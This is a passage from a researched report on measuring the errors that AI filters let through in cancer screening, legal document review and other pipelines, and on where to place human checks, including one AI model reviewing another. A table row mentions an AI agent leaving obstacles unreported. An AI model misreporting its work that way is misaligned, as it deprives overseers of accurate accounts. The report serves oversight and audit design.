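AITIC put each examination through both strategies, so it could compare them on the same women. But this also meant that a woman was still recalled if the standard readers spotted a cancer that the AI strategy had cleared. The trial therefore can't show whether clearing examinations unread leads to more interval cancers or more advanced disease. Measuring that directly would take a randomised trial that left some women's examinations unread.

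The count of known cancers is also incomplete. The AI strategy's radiologists didn't read the examinations that the AI cleared, so the trial knew only about the cancers in them that the standard readers had found. As in the Norwegian records, more cancers will probably appear later among the cleared examinations, so the 95.6% is likely to fall, even if some of those cancers weren't visible at screening. The 94.6% could fall too.

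The figure of 11 might have been even lower if the standard readers had seen the software's results. In the year before AITIC, Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 11,998 women in the same programme whose radiologists could see the software's findings on every examination. The software classified 7,917 of the women as low-risk, and radiologists found a cancer in only one of them. At the rate in AITIC, where the standard readers worked without the software, they would have found about four. One case is too few to rule out chance, but the difference is in the same direction as in PRAIM. To measure how many cancers a filter misses, a trial should have people read the cleared cases without telling them that the software classified them as normal.

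AITIC's readers weren't entirely typical either, because they knew they were taking part in a trial. Those who worked with the software also knew that colleagues were reading everything in parallel. Radiologists might read more cautiously, or recall more women, if they were the programme's only human check.

### MAVARIC and the parts of a slide that nobody saw

Machines were choosing what people looked at in cervical screening long before deep learning. A cervical sample contains tens of thousands of cells, and a trained screener traditionally looks over the whole slide under a microscope. In the 2000s, two companies sold imaging systems that scanned the slide first and directed the screener to a small number of areas, or fields, that seemed most likely to contain abnormal cells. One system chose 22 fields per slide and the other 10. If the screener saw nothing suspicious in those fields,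 the slide counted as negative and nobody looked at the rest.

In 2011, Kitchener and colleagues published the results of MAVARIC, an English trial with 73,266 samples. Screeners read some samples only in the traditional way and the others both that way and with machine assistance. On the samples read both ways, machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than traditional reading for moderate precancer or worse (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%). If traditional reading had a sensitivity of 79%, machine-assisted reading would have a sensitivity of about 73%. Specificity improved by only 0.6%. Screeners could read 60% to 80% more slides with machine assistance, but Kitchener and colleagues concluded that the loss of sensitivity was too large to recommend the systems for primary screening.

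Like AITIC, this study compared two strategies on the same samples, and the filter rule applies again. The machine had to choose a field that contained abnormal cells, and the screener had to recognise them. The overall result doesn't show which step failed more often. A screener who sees only a few fields also can't notice slightly odd cells elsewhere on the slide, which might have prompted a closer look.

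One of the systems could also label whole slides as needing no further review, and this worked much better than showing people only part of a slide. Kitchener and colleagues estimated that in routine screening samples, leaving those slides unread would have missed fewer than 1% of cases of moderate precancer or worse. Labeling had far fewer chances to miss disease because the machine used the label only for slides it could classify with the most confidence, whereas it chose fields on every slide, including those from women with disease.

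### Why the results differ

The recent studies all found more cancers with AI, while MAVARIC found less disease with machine assistance. One obvious reason is the quality of the machines. The software in MASAI was trained on more than 200,000 examinations, including mammograms in which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer, and it performs about as well as a radiologist. The cervical systems used an earlier generation of image analysis.

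But the designs that produced the recent gains also gave readers extra help. The table includes the AITIC calculation for unaided readers and a simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues that left about half of the Malmö examinations unread and gave radiologists no help with the rest.

| Study | Share left unread | Help for human readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
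| GEMINI | None | Second look at cases the AI flagged | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| PRAIM | None | Tags and alerts | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| MASAI | None | Scores and marks | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| AITIC | 63.6% | AI support on the cases they read | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| AITIC, unaided readers (calculated) | 63.6% | None | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Malmö (simulated) | 49.5% | None | 8.2 | 8.6 |

The rates can't be compared between rows, because the programmes screen women of different ages at different intervals. Within each row, detection rose by at least one cancer per 1,000 women where AI drew readers' attention to suspicious cases, and fell where AI only took cases away from readers.

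*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a wider review, fits this pattern. It combined 13 studies with about a million examinations. When AI decided how many people would read each examination, the detection rate was almost the same as in conventional screening (2% higher, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 7% higher), and there were 11% fewer recalls. Nearly all the studies were simulations on old data. Detection fell in the two simulations where the software could only clear examinations, by 5% in Malmö and by less than 1% in an American study. It rose in two others where the software could also recall women by itself. In the two studies that only showed the AI's marks to readers, detection was 31% higher, though the confidence interval ran from 10% lower to 91% higher.

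A screening programme can't safely copy its threshold from another programme. MASAI, AITIC and the Malmö study all used the same version of the software, whose makers designed each score from 1 to 10 to apply to about a tenth of examinations. Scores up to 7 should therefore cover about 70%. They covered 76% of examinations in MASAI, 64% in AITIC and 85% in Malmö, where they included 17% of the cancers found at screening. The studies differed in their equipment, the type of image and the women screened. If a programme in Malmö had used AITIC's cut-off for tomosynthesis, it would have left far more examinations unread than it expected and missed those cancers.

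The effect of a filter also depends on what the programme does with the time it saves. Reading a tomosynthesis examination takes longer than reading a mammogram, which has discouraged programmes from adopting the more sensitive method. Dahlblom and colleagues assumed that it takes twice as long, so a programme that left half of the tomosynthesis examinations unread could switch methods without any additional reading time. In Malmö, this would have found 121 cancers, six fewer than reading all the tomosynthesis examinations but 26 more than reading all the mammograms. The six women whose cancers the filter missed would have been worse off than if someone had read their images. But a programme without enough radiologists to read every tomosynthesis examination has to compare the filter with the screening it could otherwise provide.

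## How can the errors the reviewer never sees be counted?

We know about the six cancers that a filter would have missed in Malmö only because radiologists had read every examination. Most organisations install a filter because they can't do that much reading. They can still estimate how many errors it misses, for example by checking a sample of the cleared cases, planting known errors, or counting the errors discovered later. However, each method can produce a reassuring estimate that is unreliable.

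### Random audits of cleared cases

The most direct method is to draw cleared cases at random, find the correct answer for each, and scale up the result to all cleared cases. In the running example, the filter clears 9,400 cases, including 50 targets. An auditor who checks 300 random cleared cases will find 1.6 targets on average, and has about a one in five chance of finding none.

Finding no targets in a random sample of 300 cleared cases is weak evidence that the filter misses few targets. If a share p of the cleared cases are targets, the chance that n random cases include none is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So when a sample of n cases contains no targets, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". For a sample of 300, the limit is 1%, or 94 of the 9,400 cleared cases. Since the filter passed 150 targets to the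 reviewer, its sensitivity could be as low as 150 out of 244, or 61%.

Larger samples narrow the estimate slowly. An audit of 940 cases that finds 5 missed targets gives the right estimate of 50 misses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 113, which puts the filter's sensitivity between 57% and 89%. The precision depends mostly on how many misses the auditor finds, not on how many cases they check. At this rate, finding 20 misses would take about 3,760 checks.

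If the software gives each case a score, the misses probably cluster just below the threshold, so an auditor can check a larger share of the cases there. Suppose the 1,400 highest-scoring cleared cases contain 40 of the missed targets and the other 8,000 contain 10. If the auditor checks 140 cases from the first group and 160 from the second, the chance of finding no missed targets is about 1%, compared with 20% for an ordinary random sample of 300. Each checked case represents 10 cleared cases in the high-scoring group and 50 in the other, so the auditor has to weight the results. Finding four targets in the high-scoring group and none in the other would give an estimate of 4 × 10 + 0 × 50 = 40. Treating the 300 as an ordinary random sample would give 125.

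An audit that checks only cases near the threshold can't reveal those the software got wrong with high confidence. Even if 160 checks find no targets, there could still be up to 150 among the 8,000 low-scoring cases.

#### The elusion test

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over its relevant documents. Software often ranks the collection by likely relevance, and people review the highest-ranked documents. Lawyers use an elusion test to check for relevant documents left out of the review. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide from an association of legal-discovery specialists, defines this test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. Elusion is the share of these set-aside documents that are relevant.

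According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The paper says this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among lawyers. The 2-point margin does not apply to the share of all relevant documents that the review found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that quoting the margin makes that share look far more precise than it is.

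Suppose a firm has found 10,000 relevant documents and left 500,000 unread, and a sample of 2,399 unread documents contains 24 relevant ones. Elusion is only 1%, but that implies the firm missed about 5,000 relevant documents and found only 67% of the total (95% confidence interval 57% to 76%).

An elusion test can also miss the reviewer's mistakes. In the running example, it could reveal the 50 targets that the filter cleared but not the 15 that the reviewer overlooked. System sensitivity would then seem to be 135 out of 185, or 73%, instead of the true 67.5%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling the documents that people have reviewed too, both accepted and rejected. It also helps to count documents that reviewers judged irrelevant as part of the discard pile, as the court-appointed special master did in a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan,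 according to the law firm Sidley.

The judge's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) required a fuller check. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken*, an expert on the case had to judge 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. The documents were mixed together, and the expert didn't know which group each one came from. Otherwise, an auditor who knows that a document had been discarded will expect it to be irrelevant.

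#### Which side to sample

Most organisations check the cases the software flagged, because there are fewer of them and a larger share of them are what the organisation is looking for. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. Farahat had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not, to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the adverts it labelled remote were remote according to their text, so a check of flagged adverts would have found few errors. But employers had marked 4,787 adverts as remote, and the model had missed 2,637 of them, or 55%.

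The misses were also systematic. The model caught short adverts that announced remote work at the top but tended to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long ones were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. Labelling more adverts with the same model would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting this bias.

Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records, drawn from both the flagged and unflagged sides, before deciding how to allocate the remaining checks. In the LinkedIn data, the estimate from the first 350 records was about 22 misses for every false alarm, so the remaining checks belonged on the unflagged side. Farahat then improved the labels by treating adverts as remote if the only location they gave was "United States". With those labels, the pilot results supported sampling both sides. Checking the flagged side may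 be enough if misses are few and resemble the cases the software caught. A pilot can also be too small to settle the question. In one simulation, 400 records contained only four misses, and the method gave no verdict.

The usual formula for dividing up an audit assigns more checks to groups where the pilot found more errors, so it would assign none to a group where the pilot found no errors. Farahat instead assumes an error rate of 3/n for such a group, where n is the number of items checked. This matters most for large groups. About 28,500 adverts were unflagged and contained no keyword suggesting remote work. Early in the audit, the upper limit on remote jobs among them was 3.3%, or about 940 adverts. After readers had checked 336 and found no remote jobs, the limit was 0.9%, or about 250.

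#### An audit of excluded bug reports

Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, estimated how many relevant records a filter in their own study had wrongly excluded. They were collecting reports of a particular kind of fault in the software that prepares AI models to run on computer chips. Language models screened 7,509 public records and excluded 6,729. Two people then independently judged a random 600 of the excluded records, without seeing the models' decisions, and found four reports that belonged in the study. At that rate, the filter missed about 45 reports among all the excluded records (95% confidence interval 14 to 111). Of the records that passed the filter, 264 turned out to be genuine, so the filter kept about 85% of the genuine reports (interval 70% to 95%).

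The 600 records were drawn in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one of the missed reports. An audit of only the first batch would have found none.

Li and colleagues also set a pass mark that was much easier to meet than it sounds. They decided in advance that the filter would pass if at least 95% of the audited exclusions were correct, which allowed up to 21 misses. But 21 misses would have implied about 236 missed reports overall and a sensitivity of only 53%. When targets are rare, nearly every exclusion is correct even if the filter is poor, so an organisation should set its pass mark for sensitivity instead.

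The two reviewers agreed on 592 of the 600 records (98.7%) before discussing them, but the eight disagreements were twice as many as the four misses they finally counted. If they had counted eight misses, the estimated sensitivity would have been about 75%.

### A full human review in parallel

An organisation can also have people review every case for a limited period and see what they find among the cases the filter would have cleared. The reviewers shouldn't see the software's output, as in the GEMINI study by de Vries and colleagues.

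The count will include only the errors those people can recognise. In the running example, the usual reviewer would catch 25 of the 50 targets that the filter clears, so a parallel review would find half of the filter's misses. That is the right number for deciding whether to install the filter, since it shows how many catches the organisation would give up, but it understates how many errors remain.

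The method takes a lot of work when targets are rare. In the AITIC trial, two radiologists read each of the 19,917 examinations that the software had cleared, according to OncoDaily. They found 11 cancers in nearly 40,000 readings, or about one per 3,600. Even after 22 months, the count was small enough that chance alone could easily have made it 6 or 19.

A much shorter run can reveal a fault that affects every case. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, which did not affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

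Laboratories that examine cervical smears have tried a quicker version, in which somebody looks briefly at everything. *Technological advances*, a review of screening in Wales, reports that experts preferred a 60-second recheck of every negative slide to a full re-reading of 10% of them, because evidence showed it was as good at preventing missed disease. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a Montreal laboratory that used quick looks to measure its staff's sensitivity. Over 16 months, staff looked briefly at all 51,792 routine smears. At 45 to 90 seconds each, this would have taken about 650 to 1,300 hours.

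A quick look misses some targets, so its count is too low. A laboratory can correct the count if it knows what share a quick look catches. At least two Welsh laboratories measured that share by slipping in slides they knew to be positive. If staff catch 40% of the known slides and find 20 new cases, the estimated total of new cases is 50 (20 ÷ 0.4).

### Capture-recapture

If two checks cover the same cases, the overlap between their findings gives some idea of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and taking a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

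In AITIC, standard reading found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228, with 174 in common. Standard reading therefore found 76% of the cancers that the AI strategy found. If it also found 76% of those that the AI strategy missed, then the 24 cancers that only standard reading found came from a group of about 31, and both strategies missed the other 7. As a formula:

Missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both

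This gives 24 × 54 ÷ 174 = 7.4. Epidemiologists use the same approach to count patients who appear in neither of two databases. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives a version of the calculation with a confidence interval, which here runs from about 1 to 14. It also lists the assumptions: the population is fixed, researchers can match the same case across both sources, the sources are independent, and all cases are equally likely to appear in a given source.

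Seven is implausibly low as a count of all the remaining cancers. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports 208 interval cancers after 129,385 screening examinations at a Norwegian hospital. At that rate, AITIC's 31,301 women would have about 50, though the AI strategy may have prevented some by finding cancers early. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9% to 71.7% for double reading in Germany. If the 198 cancers in Córdoba were a similar share of the total, between 24 and 31 cancers were missed by both strategies.

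Many of those cancers wouldn't have been visible at screening. ecancer reports an estimate that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram, which would be 10 to 15 of the 50. That range is closer to 7 than the full 50 is, and just about compatible with the confidence interval around 7.

The Norwegian records that Hovda and colleagues analysed are a better test, because they show how many cancers both checks missed. If the software's alarms are the 3% of examinations with the highest scores, radiologists alone found 1,106 cancers, the software alone flagged about 350, and both identified about 4,870. The formula predicts that both missed about 80, but the records contain about 1,460 such cancers. Even if only a fifth of those were visible at the time, the true figure would be more than three times the estimate.

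The formula fails because it assumes that radiologists do equally well on the cancers the software flags and those it misses, but they did much worse on the ones it missed. Easy cancers appear on both lists, and this large overlap makes the lists look nearly complete even though hard cancers are missing from both.

The error in the estimate is just as bad if one check can influence the other. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the second readers could see the first reader's marks. They missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the first reader had also missed. Capture-recapture would have predicted only about one cancer missed by both, based on the cancers that only one reader caught (20 and 13) and the roughly 275 that both caught.

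*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because researchers can't test whether two sources depend on each other without a third. But three AI models built from similar data might all miss the same errors, in which case the third would help very little.

Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, offer a correction for medical tests when nobody has verified the people who were negative on both. Their correction allows the tests to be related, but assumes the relationship takes the same form in people with and without the disease. Mammography doesn't seem to fit that assumption, because in the three sets of mammograms that Mastrianni and colleagues studied, the software's scores and the radiologists' were much more strongly correlated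 among women with cancer than among healthy women.

A capture-recapture estimate is most useful as a minimum. If two checks tend to miss the same errors and the formula still gives a high estimate of how many remain, the true number is probably higher. Researchers have adapted the method to help lawyers decide when to stop reviewing documents. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tests an optimistic rule based on the best estimate of what remains and a conservative one based on the 95% confidence interval. Both rules did well in simulations.

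### Planted errors

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb, so airports can't measure how often officers would miss one. Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a recorded image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and logs whether the officer reacts. At many airports, EU rules require officers who detect too small a share of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

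Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats. The researchers then asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. This sample included extra missed threats, and after adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that 34% of planted images looked unrealistic in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects or lay at odd angles, and others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

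If officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. So the unrealistic images can't have inflated the hit rate by more than about 6 points. But even a realistic image can be easier to spot than a weapon someone has carefully hidden, and the study couldn't measure that difference. Officers might also learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of a weapon.

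The airport's test covers only the final reviewer, because the weapon appears in an image that the officer is already about to see. To test a filter, the organisation has to plant targets before it. The applicant who reapplied to iTutorGroup with a later date of birth did this with a single case. In the running example, if 100 planted targets were typical of real ones, the filter would pass about 75 to the reviewer, who would catch 67 or 68. The 95% confidence interval for the filter's sensitivity would run from about 65% to 83%. This is narrower than an audit of 940 cleared cases would give, because every planted case is a target.

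But that interval applies to the planted errors, and real ones may be harder to catch. People tend to invent the kinds of error they already know about. Real misses found by a random audit are better to plant, because at least one of them has already got past the software. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove planted cases before anybody acts on them.

### Following outcomes

Some missed errors come to light later. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, linked about three million Polish cervical smears from 2010 to 2013 to the national cancer registry. Of the 1,919 smears followed by invasive cervical cancer within 42 months, screening had reported 1,306 (68%) as abnormal and 613 as normal.

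The main drawback of this method is the time it takes. The normal smears in this study were re-read between 2019 and 2021, more than five years after the women were screened. By then some laboratories had destroyed their slides, as the law allowed, and one refused to hand them over. The audit covered 374 of the 613. An organisation that may want to investigate later has to keep its cleared cases, along with a record of the software version and settings. Even then, it may get an accurate measurement only after it has stopped using the software.

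In many fields, most errors never surface. Suppose a fifth of the 50 targets the filter missed come to light within a year. The organisation would count 10 misses and put the filter's sensitivity at 150 out of 160, or 94%. It could multiply the 10 by five if it knew that only a fifth surface, but it usually doesn't know the fraction. The errors that surface are also unlikely to be typical. A customer may complain if the software wrongly rejects a claim, but won't if it wrongly pays one.

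Outcomes can also overstate the number of misses, because many cancers found later weren't visible at screening. A fair count includes only the cancers that readers should have acted on, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

### Choosing a method

The table applies each method to the running example, in which the filter really misses 50 targets.

| Method | Misses it would report | Extra work |
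|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 940 cleared cases | 50 on average, usually between 10 and 90 | 940 checks |
| Full parallel review by the usual reviewer | 25 | 9,400 checks |
| Capture-recapture, using the parallel review | About 28 | An expert recheck of the passed cases |
| 100 targets planted before the filter | About 50, or fewer if they are easier than real ones | Making and removing 100 cases |
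| Following outcomes, if a fifth of misses surface | 10 | Little checking, but a long wait |

A random audit is the best default if a careful auditor can establish the truth, because it doesn't depend on what the usual reviewer notices or on anyone's skill at inventing errors. When the software writes drafts, there is no set of cleared items to sample, so the auditor samples finished drafts and compares each with its whole source. If targets are so rare that a sample of practical size would probably contain none, planted errors are more informative. A parallel review makes most sense before an organisation first relies on a filter, when people are still doing the full job anyway. Tracking outcomes is useful wherever missed errors cause visible harm, but it is too slow to be the only check on software that changes every few months.

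### When auditors can't recognise the target

All these methods except planting need somebody who can tell a target from a non-target, and experts sometimes can't. Macios and colleagues had three pathologists, each with about 30 years of experience, re-read the 374 smears, mixed with ordinary ones. At least two of the three called 204 of the 374 (54.6%) abnormal, which suggests that screeners had misread more than half of them. But the pathologists also called 198 of 830 ordinary smears with normal results (23.9%) abnormal, and they often disagreed with one another.

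Because the study included those ordinary smears, we can make a rough correction:

True share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (auditors' sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The pathologists confirmed 24 of 27 control smears that screening had reported as abnormal, a sensitivity of 88.9%. The corrected share is then (54.6 − 23.9) ÷ (88.9 − 23.9), or 47%. This figure is approximate because there were few abnormal controls and they were probably easier than the missed ones. Some of the "normal" controls may also have been abnormal, which would make the correction too large.

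The same pathologists could not usefully audit a random sample from a pile in which targets are rare. If they reviewed all 9,400 cleared cases in the running example with the same error rates, they would produce about 2,230 false alarms and 44 correct detections. Macios and colleagues got a usable answer because they started with women who had developed cancer, so real abnormalities were common among the smears.

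Extra information can help reviewers find errors that more expertise would not. Li and colleagues gave their auditors later comments, software patches and test results as well as the original reports. In Farahat's study, about half of the remote jobs that the model missed had adverts that didn't mention where people would work. No reader could have recognised these jobs as remote from the text, but the location field identified many of them.

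Farahat recorded cases that remained unclear as undetermined and calculated the results twice, once using the employer's label and once treating every unclear job as not remote. The estimated pay gap barely changed (0.136 and 0.138 on a logarithmic scale), so the unclear cases had little effect on it. If the two estimates had been far apart, the result should have been reported as the range between them. Farahat also hid the salaries from the readers. A person had first read 200 of the adverts with the salaries visible, and a comparison with a later blind re-reading suggested that seeing the pay had made that person more likely to call a well-paid job remote.

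An organisation that can't count its misses may still be able to tell which of two filters misses fewer. Grossman, in *Selected publications*, makes this point about a 2016 comparison of document-search systems, arguing that independent judgements of a properly drawn random sample allow a fair comparison even if some judgements are wrong. But those mistakes must not favour either system. If the people judging the sample overlook the same subtle errors as one filter, that filter will look better than it is.

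## Where should human checks be placed?

An organisation that finds its pipeline misses too many errors can improve the software, or change when people check and what they see. Someone could check the inputs and settings before the software runs. The reviewer could judge each case before seeing the machine's answer, or get the source material and a list of what the software excluded. The organisation could also add a second automated check that differs from the first. The table shows which upstream errors each change could catch.

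| Error | Check before the software runs | Judge before seeing the answer | Show sources and exclusions | Add a different automated check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case wrongly cleared or rejected | If a wrong rule or threshold caused it | Only if the person also judges cases the software would clear | Yes, if someone looks at the exclusions | Only if it runs on the cleared cases |
| Case ranked too low | If a wrong rule caused it | Only if the person sees the case in time | Rarely in time | Yes, if it runs at once |
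| Fact left out of a draft | Rarely | If the person was present or reads the source | Yes | Sometimes, if it can read the source |
| Obstacle an agent didn't report | Often | Rarely | Yes, with a record of the agent's actions | If it can read that record |
| Error in the set-up | Yes | Through repeated disagreements | If totals reveal a pattern | Only if its own set-up is different |

### Checking before the software runs

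Manufacturers were debating where to put inspections long before AI. The American quality expert W. Edwards Deming wrote 14 principles for managers. The third, as listed in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, is to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and build quality into the product from the start.

Human inspectors make many mistakes. Error rates of 20% to 30% are typical in visual inspection, as See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See describes an experiment in which 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. At those rates, if 1 part in 100 were defective, only about 1 in 42 rejected parts would be defective. Using the inspectors' confidence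 ratings to guide repeat inspections wasn't an effective way to improve accuracy.

The Toyota engineer Shigeo Shingo wanted factories to catch mistakes before they turned into defects. Grout and Downs describe his types of inspection in *A Brief Tutorial*. Judgment inspection sorts bad products from good ones, and Shingo cautioned against relying on it. Informative inspection uses what inspectors find to correct the process. Source inspection checks that the conditions for doing a step properly are in place before it begins.

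Grout and Downs give an example from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts to the underside of a metal panel. The operator couldn't see the nuts, and if the feed jammed, the machine would complete its cycle without one. Sometimes nobody noticed until workers had welded the car together and a bolt had nothing to screw into. The company ran a wire through the electrode so that current flowed only when a nut was there, and the machine stopped if one was missing.

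An AI agent that writes a sales forecast without last month's figures makes much the same mistake. Before the agent starts, software could check that the file exists and has the right date, and stop the job if either check fails. This would take almost no time and wouldn't depend on the agent's report.

People can also catch a wrong setting early. The University of Oregon's HEDCO Institute recommends testing AI tools that screen research papers on papers people have already screened, deciding what error rate is acceptable, and choosing a threshold that achieves it. It also advises repeating these audits as a project grows. The audits take some work before launch and after each change, but far less than checking every case.

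Someone can also watch for signs that errors are becoming more common. According to See and colleagues, people do not find defects effectively when only one product in a million is defective, so factories look for changes in the process that make defects more likely. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, the sharp drop in referrals under one set-up would have been such a sign.

Source inspection works only if somebody knows which conditions to check, and the evidence for it comes mainly from factories. A missing nut or file is easy to define, but when software misjudges one mammogram in a thousand, usually nobody can say what they should have checked beforehand. If a process isn't understood well enough for source inspection, Grout and Downs recommend checking the result of each step. In a pipeline that transcribes and then summarises a consultation, someone would check the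 transcript before the second model used it.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer can record a judgement, then look at the machine's answer and reconsider if the two differ. A University of Glasgow project on evidence reviews describes this sequence, which is also common in medical imaging. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls it the second-reader approach and notes that many approved AI products use it.

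Whether people see the source material or the AI output first seems to matter. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with AI summaries of customer reviews, found that the summaries influenced people most when they came first, especially if they were negative. They had much less effect on people who had already formed an opinion from the reviews. But the experiment studied shoppers choosing products, so its findings may not apply to trained reviewers looking for errors.

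Having a first opinion doesn't help much if the person isn't confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered before seeing an AI model's answer. When the two differed, participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% when they were most confident. The researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, and it covers only 206 disagreements among 27 people. It also doesn't show whether participants would have followed the AI more often if they had seen its answer first.

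The main drawback is that the person has to do the whole task, which in the running example means judging all 10,000 cases instead of 600. The reviewer would catch 160 of the 200 targets, and comparing those judgements with the filter's selection could reveal another 15, for a total of 175 instead of the pipeline's usual 135. Having the reviewer judge first on only the 600 cases the filter passed might prevent some automation bias, but it would still miss the 50 targets the filter cleared.

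A compromise is to have people judge first on a random share of all cases. This would also show how often the person and the machine make the same mistakes.

Someone also has to arbitrate when readings disagree. Sossavi and colleagues cite the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which software replaced the second of two radiologists. This halved the number of independent readings and preserved cancer detection, but arbitrations rose by 38%. In another evaluation they cite, total human reading fell by 41% while arbitrations rose by 11%. The time saved was much larger than the time added, but the London study found that cancers can be missed in arbitration.

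### Showing the source material and the exclusions

People are more likely to check an answer if checking is easy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied on AI less when verifying its recommendation took less effort than solving the problem themselves. Software could link each sentence of a clinical note to the part of the transcript that supports it, so the doctor wouldn't need to search the whole conversation.

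Those links would help the doctor find invented facts but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the note to link from. To find omissions, the doctor needs to see which parts of the transcript the note didn't use. Software could highlight those parts, but much of any conversation is small talk, so the doctor might soon learn to ignore the highlighting.

A list of the cases a filter excluded can also help a reviewer find errors. In the iTutorGroup case, a list of rejected applicants with their ages would have quickly exposed the age rule. But a list of 9,400 cleared cases would take 13 hours to read at five seconds each. A reviewer would get more use from totals for each group of applicants or type of claim, the cases closest to the threshold, and a small random sample.

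Software may give unreliable reasons for its exclusions. *Give Us the Tools and We Will Finish the Job* (2025) tested EasySLR, an AI tool that selects studies for medical evidence reviews. Its reasons for excluding a study matched the human reviewers' reasons only 30% to 40% of the time. Some of those differences may be harmless, since a study can fail several criteria and either reason could be correct. But the tool also excluded too many eligible records in a review of economic studies. A reviewer who looked only at its stated reasons might not have noticed, so the list of exclusions should link to the records themselves.

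### Adding a different automated check

An organisation can also ask a second AI model to check the first one's work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether using a different model helps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact or an inconsistency. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions. In some, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. In others, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or one of two Google Gemini models reviewed it.

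Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%) when it reviewed each piece twice in fresh sessions. When Claude and GPT-5.4 each reviewed every piece once, they together found 85 (56.7%), a gain of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

However, GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors in one review, as many as Claude found in two. On the 145 errors where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smaller Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a weak second model may add little even if it is different from the first.

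The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by looking for keywords from the Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first round were in English. Nobody checked the matches by hand.

Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. Both missed 65 of them, whereas two independent reviewers with the same detection rates would both have missed about 54. Capture-recapture, applied to the overlap between their findings, would have estimated that only about 17 errors remained. Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors the first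 one misses.

The additional reviews also produced many false alarms. The GPT and Gemini reviews contained 1,995 findings that didn't match a planted error, or nearly four per review. Some may have been real errors that Claude had made unintentionally, but Song didn't check for these. Song attributed 187 of the unmatched findings to the reviewing model's own assumptions. Of those, 136 were incorrect claims that a feature or tool specific to Claude didn't exist. The reviewers rated 55% of the false alarms as major or critical, compared with 70% of the correct findings, so their severity ratings were little help in telling the two apart.

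No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have used these findings well. Any errors left after the second check would also be ones that two models had missed, which a person might find harder to recognise.

In a filter arrangement, the second check has to look at the cases the first one cleared, or it becomes another filter. Suppose a second program picks out 300 of the 9,400 cleared cases in the running example, including 20 of the 50 missed targets. The reviewer, who recognises about half of those 20, would catch 10. System sensitivity would rise from 67.5% to 72.5%, and the reviewer would have 50% more cases to check.

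### The case for a final check

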